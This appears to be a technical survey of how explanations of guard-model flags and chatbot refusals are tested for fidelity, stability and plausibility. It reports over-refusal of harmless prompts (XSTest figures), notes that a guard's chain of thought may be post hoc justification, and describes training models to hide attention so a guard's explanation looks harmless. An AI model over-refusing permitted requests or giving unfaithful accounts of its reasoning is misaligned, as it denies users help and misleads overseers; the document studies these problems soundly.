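# Testing explanations of language-model safety decisions for fidelity, stability and plausibility

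## Safety decisions, their explanations and the three tests

A safety decision is a language model's choice to refuse, flag, block or allow an input based on its potential for harm. Chatbots make such decisions when they turn down a request. So do guard models, which are language models trained to classify messages or conversations as safe or unsafe and run alongside a chatbot. An explanation of a safety decision is a statement, a highlight or a set of scores offered as the reason for that one decision. The model may write the explanation itself, or a separate method may compute it afterwards.

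Researchers judge explanations of a model's safety decisions by their fidelity, stability and plausibility. Fidelity is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did. Stability is how little the explanation changes when the input or the run changes in ways that should not matter. Plausibility is how well the explanation agrees with what people expect or know about the subject. Tests of all three grew out of work on image classifiers and small text classifiers, before today's chatbots existed, and each property now has several names.

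### Flags, refusals and the people who ask about them

According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a guard model judges whether a user's request is unsafe and whether the chatbot's reply is unsafe given that request. For either judgment, the usual guard estimates p(y | x), the probability of a label y (safe or unsafe) given the text x. Many guards derive this number from the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The guard in *Granite Guardian* (2024), for instance, answers "Yes" for risky text and "No" for safe text. Its developers look at the most likely first tokens, then add up the probabilities of all variants of "Yes" to get an unsafe score and all variants of "No" to get a safe score.

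A threshold then turns the score into a decision. The guard in *PGuard* (2026) scores a text token by token and flags it once the probability of an unsafe category reaches that category's threshold. Users' queries and the chatbot's replies have separate thresholds. The guard can pass flagged content to a slower model that reasons about it at length, so a flag is not always the final decision.

Refusals are harder to identify because a chatbot refuses in free text, without a score. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) measured how often chatbots refuse harmless requests. They had to read the replies themselves and sort them into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which includes replies that refuse and then answer anyway.

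In an invented example, a programmer who wants to stop a frozen program types "How do I kill a Python process that hangs?" A guard model gives the message a violence score of 0.90 and flags it because the score is above the threshold of 0.50. The model's explanation highlights only the word "kill".

The developer of this guard wants the explanation in order to find faults. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, describe explanations as a debugging aid for spotting unintended biases and places where a model could improve. An auditor reviewing a blocked prompt may instead need to check the reason for the block against an organisation's policies, ethical guidelines or the law, as Islam and Surdeanu (2026) point out in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*. In a long conversation, the auditor also needs to know where the problem is,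 because a harmful purpose can spread over several turns that each look innocent. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) observe in *Beyond Unsafe Detection* that a verdict of "unsafe" on the whole exchange doesn't provide this information.

The programmer mainly wants to know what to change. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a loan applicant in a similar position, who receives a list of things to alter before applying again. The list must contain no false positives, because the applicant will act on it. Likewise, if "kill" was not what triggered the guard, the programmer will reword her question for nothing. A scientist who studies a model for new ideas can tolerate some false positives, since she can weed them out herself.

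### Forms of explanation

An attribution is a score for how much a word, or another part of the input, contributed to the decision. The simplest way to get one is word removal, which means deleting the word, running the model again and measuring how much the output changes. Gradient methods take the derivative of the model's output f(x) with respect to each part of the input x_j, written ∂f(x)/∂x_j. A large value means that a small change to that part would shift the output a lot. Shapley values, which come from game theory, credit each word with its average contribution across all combinations of the other words. The number of combinations doubles with every added word, so in practice people estimate the values. Zhao and colleagues note that word removal has the weakness of assuming that words contribute independently. This matters for the programmer's message, because the meaning of "kill"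 depends on whether "a person" or "a Python process" follows it.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention weights set how much each position in the text draws on every other position. The model already computes these weights, so using them as an explanation takes no extra computation. Researchers have long disputed whether a large weight is a sign of importance, though many have read it as one.

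A highlight, which papers often call a rationale, drops the scores and keeps only a set of words. One can make a highlight by keeping the words with the highest attributions, or train a guard to produce it directly. Islam and Surdeanu's guard has one component that labels the prompt and another that labels the words behind the verdict. The guard in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) is instructed to list the exact unsafe words or phrases. Single words may be too small a unit, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also studies highlights of pairs of words or phrases. In the invented case, a pair could link "kill" to "Python process".

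A self-explanation is a reason the model writes for its own decision. The guard in *OmniGuard* (2025), for example, returns a written critique along with its verdict and the categories of harm. Chatbots also often give reasons when they refuse. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) includes a reply to "How can I kill a Python process?" that declines to help and adds that one should handle processes "in a safe and responsible manner". Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, is also a self-explanation. Although it comes first, it may not influence the answer. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) raises the possibility that a guard's chain of thought is post hoc, a justification for a verdict already reached.

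Internal features are patterns in a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers look for directions or clusters in these states that correspond to an idea such as violence. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 papers on evaluating explanations, classes these as concept explanations. In safety research, for example, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines harmless wording that appeared in harmful training examples and that models learned to associate with refusal. In the hidden states, harmless requests that the models rejected were closer to this wording than harmless requests they accepted.

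### What each test compares

Fidelity tests compare the explanation with the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the prediction. Researchers cannot observe that process directly, so they test what should follow if an explanation is faithful. If the guard relied on "kill", removing that word should lower the guard's score. If an explanation describes what a model has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights (the randomisation test).

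Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment should play no part in testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model. People cannot judge whether an explanation is true of a model they do not understand, and if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. The test should not use correct-answer labels either, because wrong decisions need faithful explanations as much as right ones do. They also argue against a pass-or-fail test. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input for which it is wrong. It is more useful to know how faithful an explanation is for a given model and type of input.

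A stability test checks whether an explanation stays the same when the programmer makes a harmless change, such as writing "How can I" for "How do I", or when someone runs the explanation method twice on the same message. If the guard flags the message each time but the highlight moves from "kill" to "Python", something is wrong. As Subhash and colleagues note, people tend to assume that an explanation for one input also holds for a near-identical one, and they act on that assumption. The comparison means little if the decision itself changes, which sometimes happens. According to *Safety Reconstructed*, the verdicts of many current guards are sensitive to where the evidence appears in the text.

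An unstable explanation may still be faithful. A model may reach the same verdict on similar inputs through different reasoning, and a faithful explanation would then have to change too. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many researchers nevertheless treat instability as proof of infidelity, assuming that similar decisions on similar inputs must come from similar reasoning. Stability is even weaker evidence of fidelity, since a method that highlighted the first word of every message would be perfectly stable and would reveal nothing about the model's reasoning.

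The plausibility test compares the explanation with human knowledge. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) finds that most studies of self-explanations either ask people to rate the explanation or measure how closely it matches one that a person wrote. For highlights, the usual standard is a reference highlight, the words that annotators or experts marked as the evidence. A highlight is plausible if someone who knows the subject would accept the highlighted words as evidence for the decision. An explanation can be believable as an account of the model without being plausible in this sense, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, most people would believe that a crude filter reacted to "kill", but a programmer would say that the message contains no evidence of violence.

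That comparison does not involve the model's workings. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing, whether or not the model was right and whether or not the explanation is faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the measures in their 362 papers into 41 groups, and those for plausibility almost never require anyone to alter the input or the model and observe the effect, while many of those for fidelity do. A highly plausible explanation can therefore be false of the model, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing explanation and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

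### Names that clash

Most papers on language models use "faithfulness" for fidelity and "robustness" or "consistency" for stability. Plausibility is sometimes called "persuasiveness", as in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). A bigger problem than these synonyms is that the same word can refer to different properties, so two papers with the same column heading in their results may have measured different things.

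The meaning of "consistency" varies the most. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration use it to mean that small changes to the input leave the explanation much the same. Dembinsky and colleagues call that property "continuity" and use "consistency" to mean that repeated runs on an identical input give the same explanation. Stability, as defined above, covers both. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes a third usage, by Ding and Koehn, who test whether attributions hold steady when the input or the model's configuration changes, and count the result as a measure of faithfulness.

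"Fidelity" also has a narrower sense. Some explanations are themselves small models, such as a decision tree built to imitate a large network, and their fidelity in this sense is the share of decisions on which the two models agree. A tree could score well on this measure and still reach its answers by quite different steps. "Robustness" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to the model's decisions or to the explanation. Subhash and colleagues mention that what one paper calls robustness another may call stability "or even fidelity".

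Authors also differ in which three properties they choose. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, by Klein, Lüth and colleagues, rates methods for explaining image models on faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Complexity concerns whether an explanation is concise and easy to take in. An explanation with both qualities can still pick out the wrong evidence, so a good complexity score cannot replace a plausibility result.

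### What the highlight on "kill" leaves open

Real models have made the invented guard's mistake. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "kill a Python process", and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, such as "kill a person". In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partially refused 2%. Röttger and colleagues diagnosed lexical overfitting, an excessive sensitivity to certain words or phrases. Newer models have long replaced both, but that diagnosis is still the natural first guess when an explanation highlights "kill".

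Suppose the guess is right and the guard did react to "kill". Then the highlight accurately describes the model, but the word is not a good reason to flag the message. The developer has found the fault she was looking for, and the auditor has found a block that a sensible policy on violence would not support. A low plausibility result in this case counts against the decision, not the explanation.

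But the guess may be wrong. "Hangs" also has a violent sense, and the guard may have reacted to that word or to the two words together. The work on refusal triggers suggests a less obvious possibility, that the guard could have learned to associate some harmless phrase with danger. In any of these cases, the highlight gives the wrong reason for the model's decision, however natural it looks. Dembinsky and colleagues note that, in general, a person who sees an unexpected explanation cannot tell by looking whether the model or the explanation method went wrong.

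Removing "kill" and running the guard again would help to separate these possibilities, but it would not show that "kill" is evidence of violence. Subramanian and colleagues similarly point out that, in conversations, a method that merely highlights suspicious words can seem effective when those words are removed, yet miss what made the exchange unsafe. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a study of models whose training included guidance on their explanations, describes the same limit in its own fidelity measure. A higher score indicates that the explanation better captures the model's current decision process, but it "would not establish that the model relies on the intended evidence".

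## How saliency maps and attention weights were tested

The randomisation test comes from 2018 work on image classifiers, and the main dispute over attention weights arose from 2019 work on small text classifiers. These classifiers could not write refusals, and some of the results do not apply to guard models, although the reasoning behind the tests mostly does.

### Randomising the learned weights

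A saliency map is an attribution that gives each pixel of an image a score. By 2018 researchers had many competing methods for computing these maps. Chaszczewicz recounts in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) that they compared the methods mainly by eye, because nobody had correct maps to check the results against.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed the randomisation test, which compares maps from trained weights with maps from random weights. The test can therefore be run without knowing the correct map. In the simplest case, a model computes f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation.

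For a real network, they first computed a map with the trained weights. They then randomised the top layer, the one nearest the output, and computed the map for the same image again. They continued downwards until no learned weights remained, which took 17 stages for Inception v3, a large image classifier. They also randomised one layer at a time, while the others kept their trained weights, to see which layers a map depended on.

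At each stage, Adebayo and colleagues compared the new map with the original. They used Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly the two maps rank the pixels by score, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no relation. They calculated it with and without the signs of the scores, since a pixel can count for or against a class. They also used the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns in the two maps and is closer to what a viewer would notice.

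The plain gradient passed, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to find important regions. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. It computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes its maps crisp and attractive. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation map, also failed.

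Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the sum by the difference between the two images. With several blocks of Inception v3 randomised, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when signs were ignored, but fell to zero almost at once when they were included. The two maps no longer agreed about which pixels counted for the class and which against it, though a viewer would hardly have noticed. Because the method multiplies by the image difference, the image's shapes remain in the map even if the gradient is noise.

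Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether maps depend on the training data. They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network could only do this by memorising, and it did no better than guessing on new images. The gradient and GradCAM maps again changed. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, although this network could not have learned what the digit's shape meant. They point out that an explanation of CT scans that stays the same when diagnoses are assigned at random cannot be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

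A developer could run the weight test on the guard that flagged "kill". If "kill" stayed highlighted after the developer randomized the guard's weights, the highlight could not be evidence of anything the guard had learned about violence. The label-shuffling test takes much more compute for a language model, because it requires training a second model.

### The edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness and needs no training data or classifier. When Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs, the two looked strikingly alike. The closest matches came from guided backpropagation and its variants, whose maps had also changed least under randomisation.

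They traced the resemblance to the design of image networks, using a network with a single convolutional layer. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. In a uniform patch, the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, different units are active, so the gradient changes and an outline appears whether or not the network has learned anything.

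The outline is convincing because it usually falls on the right object. Someone who knows that the classifier answered "bird" sees the outline of a bird and takes it for the reason, which Adebayo and colleagues describe as a risk of confirmation bias. For text, a fixed list of violent words could serve as the equivalent of the edge detector. It would highlight "kill" in the programmer's message, and many readers would accept this as an explanation of the guard's decision, even though the list has no connection with the guard.

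A method can also pass the randomisation test and still be useless. One that turned the model's weights into meaningless noise would pass, because its maps would change with every randomisation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting attributions, therefore treats the randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient.

### Whether the images decide the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that a failure may come from the task rather than the explanation method. A picture of a handwritten digit, for example, contains one object, which determines the label. An accurate map of the trained network would highlight the digit. An accurate map of a random network might highlight it too, because even a random network can respond to the shapes in its input. The two maps would then match even though the method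 had worked correctly. The same could happen with ordinary photographs that show a single centred object.

They therefore built tasks in which a trained network must rely on a feature that a random network would not be expected to single out. In one task, they deleted the bottom half of each digit with 50% probability and trained a network to tell whole digits from half digits. The trained network's guided backpropagation maps differed clearly from those of a random network, even on ordinary digits.

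In another task, Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy, so the correct maps for the two networks were different and known in advance. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the shape for one network and the digit for the other. Yona and Greenfeld also paired photographs, such as an espresso with a baboon, so that only one photograph in each pair determined the label. Both methods marked the espresso for the network trained on the pairs, but marked both photographs for untrained networks.

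Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation of a model must depend on the model. They object that both methods pass the test once the tasks vary, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. They support this with example maps in which the difference is easy to see, and they examined only these two methods. The original finding still holds on a standard digit task, where a guided backpropagation map looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything, and a developer could not use it to find a fault.

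### The test on text, and the choice of measure

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the weight test on BERT, an early transformer, after training it to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Integrated gradients had kept the outlines of images after randomisation, but on text its scores lost almost all resemblance to the originals, with a median cosine similarity near zero.

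They attribute the difference to the multiplication by the input. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, with no visible structure like the outline of a bird. To get one score per word, the method adds up the scores along the list, and positive and negative values tend to cancel out. We therefore cannot assume that an attribution method that works or fails on images will do the same on guard models.

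The result of a randomisation test also depends on the similarity measure. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), after the last three layers of an image classifier were randomised, one method's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals but a structural similarity of only 0.45 to 0.56. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a map that kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, although the overlap between its top tenth of image patches and the original top tenth was only 0.109, about what chance would give. Two smooth maps without negative values can have a high cosine similarity even if their peaks are in different places. When an explanation highlights words in a prompt, the overlap of the top-scoring words is the more relevant measure.

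*Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that high similarity can also mislead because top-down randomisation preserves some structure from the input and the typical sizes of activations, which can keep the scores high. The basic comparison is still in wide use, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) extends it to labels for internal features.

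### Different attention, same prediction

The dispute over attention began with older text classifiers, which often used a recurrent network to process the text in both directions and produce one hidden state per word. Attention weights, which add up to 1, set how much each state contributed to a summary of the text, and a final layer turned the summary into a prediction. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map over the words.

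Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, checked whether attention weights agree with other measures of word importance, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 0 for no agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On IMDb film reviews, attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with the effect of deleting each word. On newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, both correlations were around 0.1. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. This suggests that the low correlations come from the recurrent layers, which mix each word with its context before the model applies attention.

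Jain and Wallace then kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative review with a large weight on "waste", randomly shuffling the weights among the words changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006. Random shuffles may miss the most extreme alternatives, so for each text they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while leaving the prediction almost unchanged.

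They measured the difference between two sets of weights α₁ and α₂ by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(α₁, α₂) = ½ KL(α₁ ‖ m) + ½ KL(α₂ ‖ m), where m = (α₁ + α₂)/2 and KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The divergence is 0 if the two sets of weights are identical. It is largest, at ln 2 or about 0.69, if no word has a nonzero weight in both sets. Each nonzero weight is then twice the corresponding value in m, so both KL terms equal ln 2. In a text of two words, changing the weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 gives a divergence of about 0.37.

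The search could change the prediction by at most 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, measured as half the sum of the absolute changes in the output probabilities. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and left the prediction at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

They present the outcomes as a histogram for each dataset and give no overall success rate. For many texts, the difference in attention weights was close to its upper limit, and they write that they were "frequently able to identify maximally different attention weights" with hardly any effect on the output. The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital discharge notes. When the classifier predicted diabetes, moving the attention usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the notes are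 near-certain signs of the disease. A prompt with one unmistakably dangerous phrase may be more like these notes than like a film review.

### A trained adversary and a diagnostic model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but not the search for alternative attention weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace instead adjusted the weights directly, and separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 words, so they could adjust 179 weights to keep one number, the model's prediction, fixed. Finding such weights does not show that any trained model would produce them.

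Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the tasks needed attention by fixing all the attention weights to be equal and retraining the models. On the two news datasets, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934, so altered weights prove little about attention on tasks like these. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. To learn how much attention varies without an adversary, they also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting weights. Attention already varied a great deal for notes without a diabetes diagnosis, which makes the divergences from the original search less impressive there.

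Their own adversary was a complete model, trained to imitate the original's predictions on all texts while moving its attention away from the original's. Training minimised

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b),

where a is the adversary, b is the original model, TVD is the change in the prediction, and λ sets how strongly training rewards different attention. Such adversaries exist. On four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found models with an average divergence between 0.405 and 0.514 that classified about as well as the originals. Going further often had a price. Near the limit of 0.69, the F1 score on the diabetes notes dropped to about 0.64. On short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), attention could move almost freely.

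They then tested whether the adversary's attention weights were as informative as the original ones. They built a diagnostic model, a simple classifier that processes each word without its context, and made it combine the words using attention weights supplied from outside the model. They measured its performance by F1 score.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
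| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple classifier more than the weights it learned itself, while the adversary's weights did badly on three of the four tasks. The diabetes result may partly reflect that adversary being a worse classifier than the original (0.690 against 0.775). This does not explain the IMDb result, where the adversary itself scored 0.905 but its weights brought the simple classifier down to 0.700.

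This is good evidence that ordinary attention picks out words that matter for the task. It is weaker evidence of fidelity, because the weights can help a second model without reflecting how the original model reached its answer.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, also raise doubts about the adversary. Training it to copy the original model's predictions, including the mistakes, pushes it towards the same patterns in the data, which may lead to similar attention. A high divergence alone also cannot distinguish a false explanation from a second legitimate one, since a review may contain several strongly negative phrases and a model could attend to any of them.

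### Fidelity or plausibility

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one wants from an explanation. Someone who wants a plausible reason for a prediction need not reject attention just because other weights would have given the same result, since several good reasons can coexist. People would have to judge whether the reason shown is convincing, and neither team had asked anyone to do so. For fidelity, Wiegreffe and Pinter grant Jain and Wallace's point that if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, the weights do not show how it got from input to output. They write that their own adversaries should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation".

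Even people who know the difference between faithfulness and plausibility can easily confuse them. Tutek and Šnajder define faithful attention as attention that puts most of its weight on words a human reader would judge relevant to the task, which is plausibility by Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions.

Their proposed remedy is still useful. They suspected that recurrent networks discard so much information about individual words that the attention weight on a hidden state no longer refers to the word at that position. They therefore trained networks to keep each hidden state close to its word, or to predict masked words as a side task, and report that this makes attention more credible as an explanation. They also describe a more worrying experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to keep attention away from chosen words without losing accuracy. A developer could use this method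 to make a guard's attention map look harmless even if the guard relies on, say, the name of a religion.

Later work moved away from comparing methods with one another. According to Chaszczewicz, Neely and colleagues found little correlation among a range of attribution methods. They objected that low agreement with gradients counts against attention only if gradients are nearly right, which nobody had established. Serrano and Smith had meanwhile tested attention by removing parts of the model's internal representation until its decision flipped. They found that gradients identified the decisive parts better than attention weights did. Changing something and observing how the model responds has become the usual approach for large language models.

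### Attention and gradients in large language models

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) tested attributions on three models with several billion parameters each, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They deleted random sets of words or sentences from the input and checked whether the attribution scores predicted how much the probability of the model's response would change. Averaging the attention weights over all attention heads (parallel units that each compute their own weights) predicted these changes poorly for Phi-3.5-mini. Gradient size also predicted them less well than the authors' own method.

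That method gives each head its own coefficient. Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each, which took about 64,000 runs of the model. The weighted attention scores then predicted the effects of deletion on new texts about as well as running many deletions on each text. Attention weights in these models therefore contain information about influence, but finding which heads carry it required those runs, and the study used deletion both to train the coefficients and to test them. The result does not support using a heat map of raw or averaged attention.

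Intervening on attention directly had similar results in smaller models. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased the attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24% and tested whether this helped models retain earlier text. They found no significant benefit in GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, gains and losses that roughly cancelled out in a third model, and possible harm in a fourth. Removing or inserting such words did affect predictions. Dangal and Shakya conclude that the words contribute through what the model has computed at their positions rather than through how much attention they receive. All the models had fewer than 3.5 billion parameters and no training to follow instructions. They confirmed the shift in attention only at short distances.

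In a close parallel to the edge detector example, *LLMs Explain't* (2026) reports that transformer attention maps still looked linguistically structured after the word representations were shuffled, positions swapped or noise added to the attention scores. A tidy attention pattern between a verb and its object is therefore poor evidence that the model used that relation.

Gradients have a different weakness. They describe how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, but deleting "kill" from a prompt is a large change. The gradient would still predict the effect correctly if the output were linear, but *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) proves that where the output curves, the error of a gradient-only estimate grows with the square of the change. The problem also appears in practice. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), a comparison on 60 language-model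 failures, editing the input according to plain gradients left some failures unfixed. Editing it according to relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, fixed all of them.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, within a stated tolerance. The model must also have been trained on inputs changed in these ways. Otherwise, when words are removed from a prompt, the model's output may change more because the text is unusual than because a particular word is missing.

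A prompt can also influence a model's decision indirectly, through text the model generates before deciding, which further complicates attribution. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces this indirect influence. On two question-answering datasets, its method beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, by 11% on average. The experiments with language models described here used tasks such as question answering, summarisation and text prediction, so a developer would have to test how well attention or gradients account for a refusal or a flag on the guard itself.

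Such a test needs its own controls. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines what can be learned by switching off a single attention head in GPT-2. The effect supports a causal claim about that head only if it exceeds the effect of switching off comparable heads, on data not used to choose the head. The measure must also be able to register a change. GPT-2 got 0% on an arithmetic task, so no intervention could lower its score, and 99.5% on a copying task, where a real loss of confidence might leave the answer unchanged. A guard's verdict can hide an effect in the same way. If deleting "kill" lowers the violence score from 0.90 to 0.55, the message still exceeds the 0.50 threshold, and someone who recorded only the flag would conclude that the word made no difference.

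## Fidelity of highlighted words

One can test a highlight's fidelity by deleting the highlighted words and running the model again, or by deleting everything else. DeYoung and colleagues turned these checks into two scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, for the 2020 benchmark ERASER. Both are now standard for language models. Yeh and colleagues had already proposed a related measure for attributions, infidelity.

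### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

Let s(x) be the model's score for the decision it made on the input x. For the guard that flagged the programmer's message, this is the violence score. Let R be the highlighted words, x∖R the message without them and x_R the highlighted words alone. Then:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x∖R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x_R)

The guard gave "How do I kill a Python process that hangs?" a score of 0.90. If removing "kill" lowers the score to 0.30, the comprehensiveness of the highlight is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. This large fall is good because it means the score depended heavily on the word. If "kill" alone scores 0.85, the sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, a small fall, which is also good because the word produces nearly the same score without the rest of the prompt.

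Comprehensiveness can never exceed the original score, so a guard that flags a message at 0.55 cannot get more than 0.55 for any highlight. Comparing guards that differ in confidence is therefore risky. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, point out that the original score affects the two measures in opposite ways. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness cancels out the original score and leaves s(x_R) − s(x∖R), which cannot exceed 1 and is 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55 in the example.

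Highlights also need to be of similar length, because one that covers the whole message has a perfect sufficiency of 0 but gives the developer no information. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also averaged their scores over highlights containing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. Sun compares highlights of single words with highlights of phrases, and adjusts them so that each removes the same number of tokens. Sun also uses a yes-or-no version of both measures, which counts how often the decision changes when the highlighted words are removed and how often it stays the same when only those words are kept. This version works for models that give no score, but it misses any fall in score that doesn't cross the threshold.

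Published tables need careful reading because researchers use different sign conventions. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) treats lower comprehensiveness as better.

Infidelity tests whether an attribution predicts how the score will change:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

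Here I is a random change to the input, φ is the list of attributions, and E is the average over many such changes. If the changes are deletions, φ·I is the sum of the attributions of the deleted words. Suppose an attribution method gives "kill" 0.50 and "hangs" 0.10. If deleting "kill" lowers the score by 0.60, the squared error is (0.50 − 0.60)² = 0.01. If deleting "hangs" lowers the score by 0.10, the error is 0. The average over these two deletions is 0.005, and a lower average means higher fidelity.

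The infidelity score depends on which changes one tries, how often, and how one defines a word's absence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists several definitions, including a fixed blank, a sample from the training data and an average over inputs that share the remaining words. These generally give different attributions for the same decision, so an infidelity score means little unless the definition is stated.

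### Two alarming words

Suppose the programmer writes "Which process is murdering my battery, and how do I kill it?" The guard again gives a score of 0.90, and the explanation again highlights only "kill". Without that word the message still scores 0.88, because "murdering" is still there, so comprehensiveness is 0.02, which is very poor. But "kill" alone scores 0.87, so sufficiency is 0.03, which is excellent.

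Both results are correct, because "kill" was enough to trigger a flag but the guard would have flagged the programmer without it. If she deletes the highlighted word, the guard will flag her again, so the bad comprehensiveness score is the relevant one for her. A developer listing words that set off the guard needs to include "kill", but would have left it out by relying on comprehensiveness.

The reverse can also happen. A guard might flag "kill" only when "hangs" is in the same message. Deleting "kill" would then clear the message, but the guard would not flag "kill" alone, so the highlight would do well on comprehensiveness and badly on sufficiency.

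*Lost in Interpretation* (2026), a study of explanations across languages, found reason to distrust explanations with good sufficiency but low comprehensiveness. When a model explains in English a decision about text in another language, it may cite evidence that reads well by itself but was not needed for the decision. The study treats this pattern as a sign of neat summaries that miss the cues the model used. The battery message shows that the pattern can have a more innocent cause, since "kill" may be a real cue with a backup. One can look for a backup by deleting "murdering" and then "kill" as well. If the score collapses only after the second deletion, the guard was using "kill" all along.

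### Opposite rankings

The measures can even disagree about which of two explanations is better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this with a small constructed example in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. The input has four features, which can stand for four words, and the model's score never falls when a word is added, so the disagreement does not depend on strange model behavior. The table rescales their numbers so that the full message scores 1.00.

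| Attributions of words 1–4 | Highlight (top two) | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
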